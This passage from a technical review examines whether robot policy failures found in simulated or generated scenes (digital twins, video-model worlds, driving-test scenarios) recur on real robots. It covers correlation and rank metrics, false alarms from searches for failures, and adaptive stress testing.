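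Small errors in position leave some neighbouring objects overlapping. SimFoundry therefore loads the scene into a physics engine, which pushes the objects apart until they come to rest. It resets every object's speed to zero after each time step to keep objects from being ejected, as a can was from a basket in RoboTwin. The scene is then stable at the start of a trial, although some objects may have moved from where the camera recorded them. This process doesn't reveal incorrect masses, because a cup that is three times too heavy still stands on a table.

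| Property | PolaRiS | SimFoundry |
|---|---|---|
| Visible surfaces of the room | computed from many camera views | computed from camera views, or from a neural network's depth estimates |
| Absolute size | measured with the printed board | neural network's estimate |
| Backs and undersides of objects | generated | generated |
| Position of objects | user places them | fitted to the depth estimate |
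| Mass | user's estimate | language model's estimate |
| Friction | simulator's default | language model's estimate |

Neither system measures objects' weight. SimFoundry places objects fairly accurately. On 12 test scenes, its objects were on average 6 millimetres from their true positions when nothing hid them, and 18 millimetres when other objects hid much of them. Correcting each object by hand for about three minutes reduced these errors to 4 and 7 millimetres. Ranawaka and colleagues made such corrections to the twins in which they tested policies, so their results don't show how well a fully automatic twin would do.

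Wang, He and colleagues (2025) argue that relying heavily on real captures limits the variety of scenes. Their system, *TabletopGen*, builds a scene from one photograph or a written description. An image model generates a view from above, and a language model supplies the usual size of each object. TabletopGen then picks one object whose proportions fit the generated view well and uses its size to scale the whole table. If that object is a 21-centimetre plate and the language model gives its size as 28 centimetres, everything on the table grows by a third, and a cup that should be 30 centimetres from the plate ends up 40 centimetres away. The scene may still look just like the photograph, but the cup may be out of the robot arm's reach.

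### Digital cousins

A digital cousin is a variation on a digital twin that changes the objects but keeps what a robot can do with them. The idea dates from ACDC, a 2024 system that replaced the objects in a photograph with similar models from a library and trained policies in the resulting scenes. SimFoundry, by some of the same researchers, generates the variations itself and extends them from objects to layouts and tasks.

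To make an object cousin, a vision-language model divides the object into parts, such as a mug's handle and body, and proposes changes to the shape, structure or appearance of one part. An image model draws the changed object, and the vision-language model then checks whether it is reasonable both in the real world and in the scene. SimFoundry discards objects that fail either check and turns the rest into 3D models.

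To change the layout, SimFoundry places objects relative to an anchor object, for example moving a spoon from the right of a plate to its left or on top of it. It can also add unrelated objects from a library. For new tasks, the vision-language model receives a picture of the scene and the limits of the robot's gripper, and proposes goals such as putting the tennis ball in the bowl. For one cluttered scene, it proposed 13 tasks.

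The checks on object cousins again confuse what is possible with what is common. SimFoundry's instructions tell the vision-language model to be strict and reject unusual objects. They give a green banana as an example of a good variation and a red banana as a bad one, because people rarely see red bananas. But red bananas are a real variety, common in parts of the tropics. A robot that has only handled yellow bananas might well fail on a red one, and the instructions exclude this test.

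Ranawaka and colleagues use the cousins mainly to train policies. Object cousins raised success on real robots by an average of 17 percentage points. They also report average gains of 21 points for layouts and 40 for tasks. Those gains come from trials in simulation, although the abstract presents them as real-world results.

### Two measures of agreement

To find out whether a twin is any use for testing, Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same policies on real tables and in the twins. They used seven tasks and five policies. All five policies attempted the four easier tasks without further training. Three of them attempted the three harder tasks after training on 50 real demonstrations per task. These are the success rates for putting a banana and an apple on a green plate:

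| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 72% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4% | 20% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 40% | 32% |
| DreamZero | 8% | 12% |

The Pearson correlation measures whether the simulated rates rise and fall in a straight line with the real ones. With R for a policy's real rate, S for its simulated rate, and a bar for the average over the policies, it is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √( Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² )

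The five policies average 24.8% in the real tests and 29.6% in simulation. π0.5 is 47.2 points above the real average and 50.4 above the simulated one, so it adds 47.2 × 50.4 = 2,379 to the numerator. The total for all five policies is 3,546. The two sums in the denominator are 3,789 and 3,603, so r = 3,546 / √(3,789 × 3,603) = 0.96. A value of 1 would mean that the five points lie exactly on a rising line.

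The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the mistakes in the ranking are:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only policies j that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of policy i

The simulator puts only one pair of policies in the wrong order. DreamZero scored 8% in reality and GR00T N1.6 scored 4%, but in simulation they scored 12% and 20%. Both policies get a violation of 0.04, the difference between their real rates, and the other three get 0. The MMRV is therefore (0.04 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.016. A simulator that swapped π0 and π0.5 would have a much higher MMRV, because their real rates are 0.72 apart.

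Over the seven tasks, the correlation averaged 0.911 and the MMRV 0.018. A developer choosing the best of several policies can therefore learn a lot from a twin. With three policies, as in the harder tasks, a correlation of 0.9 on a single task is weak evidence, because unrelated success rates would reach it about one time in seven. But similar results on all seven tasks are unlikely to be chance.

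### Good rankings with wrong success rates

Neither measure penalises a simulator for being too hard or too easy overall. If a simulator halved every policy's success rate, r would be 1 and the MMRV 0, yet a policy that never fails in reality would fail half of its simulated trials.

SimFoundry reports a similar case, in a task where the robot had to put a bowl on a plate and a cup in the bowl. π0 and π0.5 succeeded in 100% of their real trials, and GR00T N1.6 in 40%. In the twin, π0 succeeded in 34% of trials, π0.5 in 64% and GR00T N1.6 in none. The MMRV is 0 because no two policies with different real rates changed order, and the correlation is 0.883. But π0 failed about two thirds of its simulated trials, and an engineer who studied those failures would be studying a problem that never appeared on the real robot.

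In another task, the robot had to open a trash can, throw in a cup and close the lid. The three policies succeeded in 20%, 48% and 0% of real trials, and in 0%, 4% and 0% of simulated ones. The correlation is 0.910, but it depends on a single simulated success, because each policy had only 25 trials. If that trial had failed too, all three simulated rates would have been zero and the correlation would have been undefined.

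On the three harder tasks, the simulated rate averaged 36 points below the real one. On the four easier tasks, the two rates differed by an average of 9 points, with the simulated rate sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The twins were therefore a less reliable source of failures on the harder tasks, where policies have more steps to get wrong.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the first step of a task. On a task where the robot opens a drawer, puts a marker in it and closes it, π0 succeeded in 48% of real trials and 4% of simulated ones. When Ranawaka and colleagues started the simulation with the drawer already open, it succeeded in 52%. This suggests that the simulated drawer was harder to open than the real one, perhaps because of its estimated friction or because the handle looked different to the policy. The researchers report that starting partway raises the average correlation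 on the three harder tasks from 0.902 to 0.951. However, they compare the shortened simulated task with the complete real one, so the close match between 52% and 48% doesn't show that the twin is accurate.

Ranawaka and colleagues used the same range of starting positions in the twin and on the real table but deliberately did not match individual positions, so we can't tell from their results whether a particular arrangement that fails in the twin also fails on the table.

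### Scans with and without extra training

PolaRiS reached similar correlations with a different method. Jain and colleagues compared six real scenes at two universities with their simulated copies. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. Across policies, the simulated scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from RoboArena, a large benchmark that runs policies on real robots. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO, nearly all of these policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some did badly on the real robot.

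Before testing each policy, PolaRiS trains it a little further on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data comes from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes. Without this step, the correlations were too low to rank the policies. Jain and colleagues also found that training for too long made the correlation worse. The extra training makes the results harder to use for red teaming, because the policy tested in the simulator may have lost a weakness that the original still has, or picked up a new one.

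SimFoundry skips this extra training. When Ranawaka and colleagues rebuilt their own scenes in PolaRiS and tested policies there without it, the average correlation was more than 0.59 lower than in SimFoundry, and the PolaRiS correlation was negative on one task (−0.396). This is a fair test for someone who won't change the policy, but it doesn't test PolaRiS as its developers intended it to be used. PolaRiS also gives partial credit, for instance for reaching for the right object, while the SimFoundry results count only complete successes.

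Jain and colleagues investigated why the extra training is necessary. In one experiment, the policy saw simulated pictures while a real arm carried out its movements, and performance fell by about 25%. In another, the policy saw real pictures while the real arm copied the joint positions that a simulated arm had reached, and performance didn't fall. The simulated pictures were therefore the main problem. This doesn't show that the guessed masses and friction were accurate, however, because in the second experiment a real gripper held real objects.

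They also removed the textures from the simulated scenes, leaving plain surfaces. After the same kind of extra training, the scores still correlated reasonably well with real-world results, though less well than with splatting. Policies can therefore be ranked well in a visibly unrealistic scene, so a high correlation is not good evidence that the scene is faithful.

### Moving away from the original

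An unedited digital twin is about as plausible as a generated scene can be, but testing a policy in it may reveal little. If engineers scan the table where they recorded the demonstrations, the scene will contain nothing new to the policy. They can make the test more novel by scanning a different place or editing the twin.

Scanning another real place can add novelty without losing realism, because an ordinary kitchen can still be new to the policy. At 20 minutes each, scanning a hundred kitchens takes about 33 hours, plus travel and getting permission from a hundred households. Editing an existing scan takes much less work, but it adds something that wasn't observed in the real place.

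How much an edit reduces a scene's plausibility depends on what it changes. Moving the mug from one side of the plate to the other adds no new guesses about the mug, and a person can make the same change on the real table in seconds. Replacing the mug with a generated one adds a guessed shape, mass and friction. An engineer can check the mass of the twin's mug by weighing the original, but a generated mug has no original to check against.

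Measuring how agreement with reality falls as edits accumulate would require building real versions of the edited scenes and comparing them at each step, but SimFoundry and PolaRiS report correlations only for copies of real scenes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement, in *ReVeal*, by varying how well the copy matches the original. For each of eight workspaces, they built three versions from the same video, using a different reconstruction method for each. The objects the robot handled were the same in all three, and only the background differed. For example, some tabletops had more holes and bumps than others. They then ran three VLAs on a humanoid robot and in each version, with 50 trials per task.

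| Reconstruction method | Similarity to real pictures | Pearson r | MMRV | Average gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2DGS | 0.437 | 0.773 | 0.235 | 24.6 points |
| PGSR | 0.579 | 0.850 | 0.205 | 15.2 points |
| PGSR-D | 0.729 | 0.960 | 0.102 | 5.0 points |

The similarity is the cosine between embeddings of a real picture and a rendered one, computed with DINOv2, an image network that some VLAs use. With the best reconstruction, the average gap was 5 points, about the smallest that 50 trials on each side could show. With the worst, it was five times as large, although only the surroundings of the task had changed. This similarity also predicted which copies would agree with reality (r = 0.795) better than a standard comparison of image structure did (0.229). Similarity in the network's embeddings therefore seems to matter more than a match in the details people would measure.

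These correlations can't be compared directly with SimFoundry's. Wang and colleagues pool all 24 combinations of task and policy, so part of the correlation may come from some tasks being harder than others in both settings. Pooling is also likely to raise their MMRV, because each combination can be out of order with 23 others instead of two or four.

Reconstruction errors also differ from edits. A hole in a tabletop is a defect, while a green mug that replaces a white one may be rendered perfectly. The table shows what happens if an edit introduces defects, but not if it introduces a clean, plausible object with the wrong weight.

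SimFoundry's training experiments allow a rough comparison of edited objects with real ones. Ranawaka and colleagues trained policies in simulation, then tested them on the copied object and on unfamiliar ones, both in simulation and in reality. The comparison is rough because the unfamiliar real objects were not replicas of the simulated cousins. In one task, a two-armed robot put a pot on a stove. A policy trained only with the copied pot succeeded in 85% of simulated and 91% of real trials with that pot, but in only 17% and 14% with unfamiliar pots. Testing on the simulated cousins therefore revealed a weakness that also appeared in reality and that testing on the twin alone would have missed.

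Throwing away trash with the same robot gave the opposite result. The policy succeeded in 97% of simulated trials with both copied objects and cousins, but in real trials it succeeded 0% of the time with copied objects and 2% with cousins. Across all policies in these experiments, simulated and real success rates differed by about 31 percentage points for copied objects and 30 for unfamiliar ones. This might mean that modest changes to an object reduce the simulation's accuracy only slightly, but gaps of 30 points are large enough to hide a moderate additional error.

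### Rooms that nobody scans

Scanned scenes cover only the places someone chose to scan. The six PolaRiS scenes come from the University of Washington and Princeton, and SimFoundry's examples are mostly desks, kitchens and student rooms. Such collections are much less likely to include a hoarder's hallway or a restaurant kitchen during the dinner rush, although a robot may one day work there. People probably also clear their worktops before someone films their kitchen.

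The software also limits which scenes can be built. SimFoundry assumes that all objects stand on one flat surface, which excludes a shelf with several levels or a cup in a sink. Its default method for generating objects can't handle transparent ones, so a drinking glass needs a different model. Gaussian splatting has trouble with blank walls and glossy tabletops because they offer few points to match between frames. Today's simulators also model soft objects such as towels poorly.

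A scan also records a room at one moment, and the methods assume that the room stays still while the camera moves. The digital twin of a family kitchen contains no child reaching for a cup, no cat, and no door that opens during the task. An engineer can add a simulated person, but that person's movements have to come from the engineer or another model because the scan doesn't record how people move.

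A scan, like RoboART's pictures, can't show how heavy or slippery an object is. Suppose a gripper squeezes a one-litre milk carton with a force of 10 newtons on each side, and the friction coefficient is 0.3. It can hold 2 × 0.3 × 10 = 6 newtons, or about 600 grams. An empty carton weighs perhaps 30 grams and a full one about a kilogram. If the language model assumes that the carton is half full, the simulated robot will lift it every time, but the real one will drop a full carton. Weighing the carton would correct the twin only until someone used more of the milk.

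## Whether failures in generated scenes recur on real robots

Testing whether a failure in a generated scene recurs on a real robot requires building a real version of the scene and running the same policy there. Many researchers skip this step. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview, notes that most results for robot agents that write their own control code come from simulation alone. Researchers who do run real trials mostly compare success rates averaged over many scenes, which is easier than checking individual failures.

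### Three kinds of agreement

Simulation can match reality on which policy is better, on which kind of change hurts a policy most, or on whether a policy fails in a particular scene. A developer choosing between two versions of a policy only needs simulation to rank them correctly. Someone deciding whether to record more demonstrations with new objects or under new lighting needs it to rank the effects of those changes correctly. The premise that failures in generated scenes recur on real robots requires simulation to match reality on individual scenes.

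Suppose a policy fails in 40 of 100 simulated scenes and in 40 of their 100 real copies. The failure rates match, but the number of scenes that fail in both could be anywhere from 0 to 40. If the failures were unrelated, about 16 scenes (40% of 40) would fail in both. Rebuilding scenes that failed in simulation would then produce real failures about 40% of the time, the same as rebuilding scenes chosen at random.

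The evidence that simulated results match those on real robots is strongest for how policies rank against each other. *RoboWorld* (2026) generates video of the robot's surroundings instead of computing physics, and its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on the real-robot benchmark RoboArena. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task. In eight of them, the policy that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, although the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by 31 percentage points on average.

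Policies do not always rank in the same order on real robots as they do in simulation or in a video model. In *RoboDojo* (2026), several policies ranked differently on real robots than in simulation. *AnyRank* (2026) found a high overall correlation between a video model's scores and real results for seven policies, but the correlation depended on one policy, and the model's ranking of the other six matched the real results poorly.

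### Policies tested in generated video

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* covers all three kinds of agreement to some extent. The Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Google's video model Veo 2 on robot recordings. The model starts from a camera image and uses the arms' planned positions to generate eight seconds of video, and the policy responds to the video as it is generated. The robot has two arms and four cameras, so the model generates all four views together. People then watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure.

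The team first used ordinary scenes, with objects and backgrounds like those in the training data. They combined five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, with varied layouts and instructions, and some of the instructions were misspelled or in another language. They ran the resulting 80 pairs of scene and instruction with eight versions of a VLA, both in generated video and on the real robot. The success rates predicted from the videos ranked the eight versions accurately and rose almost in a straight line with the real rates. Including the altered scenes, the study involved more than 1,600 real trials.

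However, the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so some of the failures in the videos did not recur in reality. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70 of 100 real scenes and in 50 of the matching videos. Then at least 20 of the 50 video failures did not happen in the real scenes. The number would be higher if the policy also failed in some real scenes but succeeded in the matching videos.

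For altered scenes, an image model edited the picture from the overhead camera, and a second version of Veo 2 generated matching pictures for the other three cameras. The four kinds of change were a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could with real objects and ran five versions of the policy.

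For the version that did best in ordinary scenes, the videos correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the rank violation was 0.06. A rank violation of 0.06 would result, for example, if the videos ranked two kinds of change in the wrong order and their real success rates differed by 12 points. The correlation rests on only four points, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. Still, the result is consistent with RoboART's hardware trials, in which forecasts from edited pictures also separated the harmful changes from the harmless ones.

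The videos were also good for comparing the five versions under each kind of change except unfamiliar objects, where all five did so badly that there was little to rank. They showed how the policy failed, too. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot went for the more familiar banana.

In the safety tests, the team looked for dangerous behaviour in generated scenes. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand next to the block. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so while a pair of scissors was lying on it. The team rebuilt some of the scenes with props, including these two, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

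This shows that a dangerous behaviour found in generated video can recur on a real robot, but not how often, because the paper doesn't report how many scenarios the team generated, how many they rebuilt or how many times the robot ran in each. Two recurrences would be impressive if the team rebuilt only two scenes, but if they rebuilt twenty, most of the alarms would have been false.

The paper's stated limitations are reasons to expect false alarms. The video model has difficulty with contact, especially with small objects, and a robot that grasps things spends much of its time in contact with them. In one video, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. A failure caused by such an object could not be reproduced on a real robot. The videos last eight seconds, so they also miss any failure that comes later in a long task.

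*MANIGUARD* (2026) provides the missing rates for a different set of safety tests, using a physics simulator. Three policies ran in matched simulated and real scenes, with 30 trials per combination in each. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.91, but rates of safety violations correlated at only 0.09. The behaviour itself did carry over. For example, one policy opened a drawer only after knocking over an object, both in simulation and on the real arm. An engineer could therefore use such a simulator to learn what can go wrong, but not how often.

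### Unsafe scenes replayed on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) is an early scene-by-scene test from research on self-driving cars. The simulated scenes show a car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates partway across the road. Three numbers described each scene: when the pedestrian starts walking, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they stop. A scene counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which is about 40 centimetres from the front bumper.

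Of 1,294 scenes drawn at random, 2% were unsafe. Seven of them (two unsafe, three narrowly safe and two clearly safe) were then staged at a test site in California, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Simulated result | Scenes staged | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Narrowly safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

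In one of the five unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of scenes that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe on the track. Scenes that were unsafe in simulation were far more likely to be unsafe on the track than scenes that were safe in simulation.

The 62.5% comes from only two scenes, one unsafe in two of four runs and the other in three of four. A failure therefore often recurs in some runs of a scene but not in others. If the researchers had run the first scene only once, they could have concluded either that the failure recurs or that it doesn't. In another scene, which they ran five times, the closest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes of such differences, including a person starting the pedestrian dummy by hand.

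This study is now mainly of historical interest. The driving software dates from January 2019, and the study covers one manoeuvre at one intersection. The researchers left out a second group of unsafe scenes because the dummy's platform couldn't easily produce them. Staging the scenes took eight people one day, half of it spent on setup, which helps explain why such comparisons are rare.

### The same layouts on a simulated and a real table

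In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) made a much larger comparison for robot arms, running five policies in 45 layouts, once in a digital twin and once on a cheap real arm. Four of the policies are VLAs. The fifth is an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol writes code to control the arm and leaves the grasping to one of the VLAs, Galaxea 0.5. To match the layouts, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects onto the view from the real overhead camera and placed the real objects to fit them.

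The five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real arm, but every policy's success rate was 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation. Of the 225 pairs of trials, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm. The totals imply that 99 simulated trials failed and that 89 of these failures (90%) recurred on the real arm.

A recurrence rate of 90% is less impressive given that the real arm failed in 146 of the 225 trials. A weak policy's simulated failures will usually recur even if simulation can't predict which layouts it will fail on. MolmoAct2, the weakest policy, failed on 34 simulated layouts and 38 of the 45 real ones, so about 29 of its 34 simulated failures would recur by chance. The last column of the table gives the number expected by chance for each policy.

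| Policy | Simulated successes (of 45) | Real successes (of 45) | Simulated failures | Expected to recur by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 15 | 7.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 20 | 15.1 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 23 | 18.9 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 34 | 28.7 |
| All five | 126 | 79 | 99 | 72.2 |

Chance alone would account for about 72 of the 89 recurrences. The simulator identified some of the layouts that were hard for each policy, but most of the 90% recurrence rate comes from how often the real robot failed.

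The simulated successes were less reliable, as 57 of 126 (45%) failed on the real arm. Hickok attributes this partly to the real bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to push around, and notes that many of the larger objects were smaller in simulation than in reality.

The policies' training probably matters too. The four VLAs had learned this arm's tasks only from simulated demonstrations, so only the twin was familiar to them. Policies trained on real robots often show the opposite gap, as in the Veo study and on the harder tasks in Ranawaka and colleagues' study. Red teams usually test policies trained on real robots, so they should probably expect more false alarms than Hickok's 10 in 99.

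In a second experiment, Hickok trained one version of GR00T N1.6 on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested each in its own setting on 906 matched episodes. Real and simulated success rates across 15 combinations of task and object type had a correlation of 0.86, so largely the same combinations were hard in both settings. But single episodes had the same outcome 66% of the time, when about 49% would match by chance. When both episodes failed, the robot made the same type of mistake, such as dropping the object or choosing the wrong one, in 47% of cases. Part of the mismatch comes from comparing two different policies with objects in slightly different positions.

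Agreement measured in one set-up may also not hold in another. The developers of the simulator SIMPLER had reported that it ranks policies well. According to Hickok, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared the simulator with 1,115 new real trials of five policies and found only weak agreement on how the policies ranked.

### Why a search also finds the simulator's errors

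Hickok did not search for failures, and most of the policies failed often. Red teaming is harder when the policy is good. Suppose an engineer tries a policy in 1,000 simulated scenes, and the policy would fail in 20 of them on a real robot. The simulator detects 90% of the real failures, which is 18. It also wrongly reports a failure in 10% of the other 980 scenes, which is 98. Only 18 of the 116 reported failures (16%) are real.

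With p for the share of scenes in which the policy really fails, c for the share of those failures that the simulator catches, and w for the share of the remaining scenes that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that recur is

cp / (cp + w(1 − p))

If the policy really failed in 65% of scenes, as in Hickok's trials, the same simulator would produce 585 real alarms and 35 false ones, so 94% of the alarms would recur. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases, but a better policy leaves fewer real failures to find, while the number of false alarms stays about the same or grows.

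Hickok's results give realistic values for c and w. The twin produced a failure in 89 of the 146 trials that failed on the real arm (61%) and in 10 of the 79 that succeeded (13%). If these rates held for a policy that fails on the real robot in only 2% of scenes, about 9% of its simulated failures would recur. The rates would probably differ for another policy, but the hypothetical 90% and 10% above are not pessimistic.

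This happens even when the scenes come from a random draw. An optimiser makes it worse because it looks for the highest simulated failure rate, which can be written as

simulated failure rate = real failure rate + simulator error

A scene can score highly because the policy really struggles there or because the simulator has a defect. The optimiser will copy both with small changes, just as it would impossible scenes that a realism judge had accepted.

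The false contacts that Zhou and colleagues traced in the benchmark RoboTwin are a defect of this kind. The team ran the policy LingBot-VA in 2,060 episodes across all 50 tasks. Excluding episodes with an artifact, such as a can shooting out of a basket, raises the policy's success rate only from 90.8% to 93.0%, which someone comparing average scores would hardly notice. But 52 of the 190 failures (27%) contained an artifact. The artifacts did not cause all 52 failures, but someone studying the failures would see them often.

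The artifacts also sit close together. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions near the one where it had shot out, it shot out again in 91% of them. An optimiser that moved the can a little at a time could stay in this region and count hundreds of these artifacts as different failures.

A second physics engine can remove many of these false alarms with little extra work. MuJoCo threw out the can in only 5% of the same 300 positions. Suppose the engineer reruns all 116 alarms from the example in a second simulator that is equally accurate but makes unrelated errors. It would confirm about 16 of the 18 real failures and 10 of the 98 false alarms, so 62% of the remaining alarms would be real. The rerun would not catch errors that both simulators share, such as the same wrong guess at a carton's weight.

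Some failures found by search recur on real robots. The printed shapes from *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* and RedVLA's knife scenes both caused failures on real arms, but each study rebuilt only a handful of scenes. A direct test would take failures from a search and from a random draw in the same simulator, rebuild a sample of each, and compare how many recur. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test, so the claim that searched failures recur less often than random ones rests on the argument above and on evidence that simulator errors cluster.

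### Correcting the simulator with a few real trials

An engineer who can afford 60 real trials but thousands of simulated ones can combine the two. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim for this purpose. It estimates a policy's average real performance over a range of scenes:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

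The first term is the average simulated score f over N scenes. The second is the average of the real score Y minus the simulated score over n other scenes that have been both simulated and built. Suppose the policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 other scenes, it succeeds in 68% of the simulated trials and 58% of the real ones. The correction is −10 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 60%.

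On average, the corrected estimate is right even if the simulator is poor. But a poor simulator makes it imprecise, because the differences in the second term then vary a lot. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

With the n real trials alone, the variance is σ². The simulator therefore helps only if 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, that is, if ρ, the correlation between paired scenes, is above 0.5.

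The experiments roughly follow this rule. Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and on simulated copies of them, with more simulated objects for the first term. They scored partial successes too, so a robot that grasped an object but failed to release it over the target got 0.75. With 60 paired scores, these were the results:

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between paired scores | Real trials saved |
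|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | more than 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | more than 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

The two rows for π0 show how scene-level agreement can disappear. The fourth position was hard both in reality and in simulation. Once Badithela and colleagues left it out, the simulation results were not useful for predicting which objects π0 would do worse with. Most of the correlation of 0.59 therefore seems to come from that position rather than from agreement about individual objects.

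For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated trials with the object placed at random within a two-centimetre square, because a single simulated trial was unlikely to match a single real one. They still call predicting the real outcome from a specific starting position extremely challenging, partly because repeating a real trial can give a different result.

SureSim requires scenes drawn at random from a range the tester has chosen, so an engineer can't use it on the worst results of a search. But random sampling also works for a list of alarms. The engineer could draw 30 of the 116 alarms at random, rebuild them and count how many failures recur. If five recur, the estimate for the whole list is 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 34%. This is enough to decide whether the remaining 86 are worth rebuilding.

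The scenes to rebuild have to be drawn at random, because the easiest ones to rebuild may differ from the rest. Hickok could use only the 40 objects still available, and Fremont and colleagues skipped the unsafe scenes that their equipment couldn't easily stage.

### Real trials in scenes that someone arranged

In all these replications, a person created the conditions for the failure by placing the scissors on the laptop, timing the pedestrian dummy or laying out the objects under the overhead camera. The real trials therefore show what the robot does in those scenes, but they don't show how often the scenes occur, such as how often a household leaves scissors on a laptop.

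The same is true of SureSim's confidence interval, which holds for the range of scenes the tester chose. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 objects to represent the real objects on which they wanted to evaluate the policies. If a robot works in a kitchen with heavy pans and wet glasses instead of toy vegetables, more trials would narrow the interval without bringing it any closer to the success rate in that kitchen.

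## How likely a failing scene is in deployment

Suppose an engineer has rebuilt two simulated failures, and both recurred on the real robot. In one scene, the table is slightly higher than the tables in the training data. In the other, a knife lies across the cup that the robot should pick up. If there is time to fix only one, the choice depends on the exposure premise: how often robots in use will meet each scene, and how much harm the failure does. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

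| Scene | Times met per million tasks | Failure rate | Failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly raised table | 20,000 (once in 50 tasks) | 90% | 18,000 |
| Knife across a cup | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |

A failure with the knife would have to be 18,000 / 0.8 = 22,500 times as harmful as a failure at the table for the two scenes to rank equally. If a failure at the table takes a minute of the owner's time, a failure with the knife would have to take 22,500 minutes, or more than nine working weeks. A badly injured hand could take that long to heal, but many of these failures would end with the knife on the floor. If only one in ten injures somebody, the injury has to be 225,000 times as bad as the lost minute.

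The two failure rates, measured in testing, are nearly the same. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the frequencies, which differ by a factor of 20,000 and which trials of the policy cannot measure.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

One way to use frequencies is to build them into the search. Adaptive stress testing (AST), first used on aircraft systems, looks for the most probable way to reach a failure instead of the worst failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain why with a driving example. An oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment, so a search that only looks for crashes can always find one, however unlikely.

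AST runs a simulation in time steps. In each step t, something may happen that the system under test doesn't control, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's step or an error in a sensor. Lee and colleagues call this a disturbance, xₜ, and a model gives its probability in the current state sₜ. The search then has to

maximise Π p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure

The symbol Π means that the probabilities of all the steps are multiplied. A program trained by reinforcement learning chooses the disturbances. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end, it receives a fixed bonus if the system has failed, or a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely path to a failure has the highest total reward.

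In an invented example, a robot arm takes three steps to reach a cup while somebody eats at the same table. At each step, the cup has a 90% chance of staying still, a 9% chance of being nudged one centimetre, and a 1% chance of being knocked five centimetres. All movements are in the same direction, and the grasp fails if the cup moves at least two centimetres in total.

| What happens in the three steps | Probability | Sum of logarithms |
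|---|---|---|
| One knock, cup otherwise still | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081 | −4.82 |
| Two nudges, cup otherwise still | 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0073 | −4.92 |
| Three knocks | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 | −13.82 |

A search that maximizes how far the cup moves would return three knocks, which happen once in a million attempts, while AST returns the single knock.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound applies to each path separately. In the example, no path to failure has a probability above 0.81%, but the failing paths add up to 5.2%, more than six times as much. An engineer can therefore use AST to decide which failure to look at first, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails.

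Koren and colleagues also warn that AST needs accurate models of everyone and everything in the scenario. If knocks happened 0.8% of the time instead of 1%, two nudges would be more likely than one knock, and AST would return a different failure. Lee and colleagues say the model of the disturbances can come from experts or from data. They mainly applied AST to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers.

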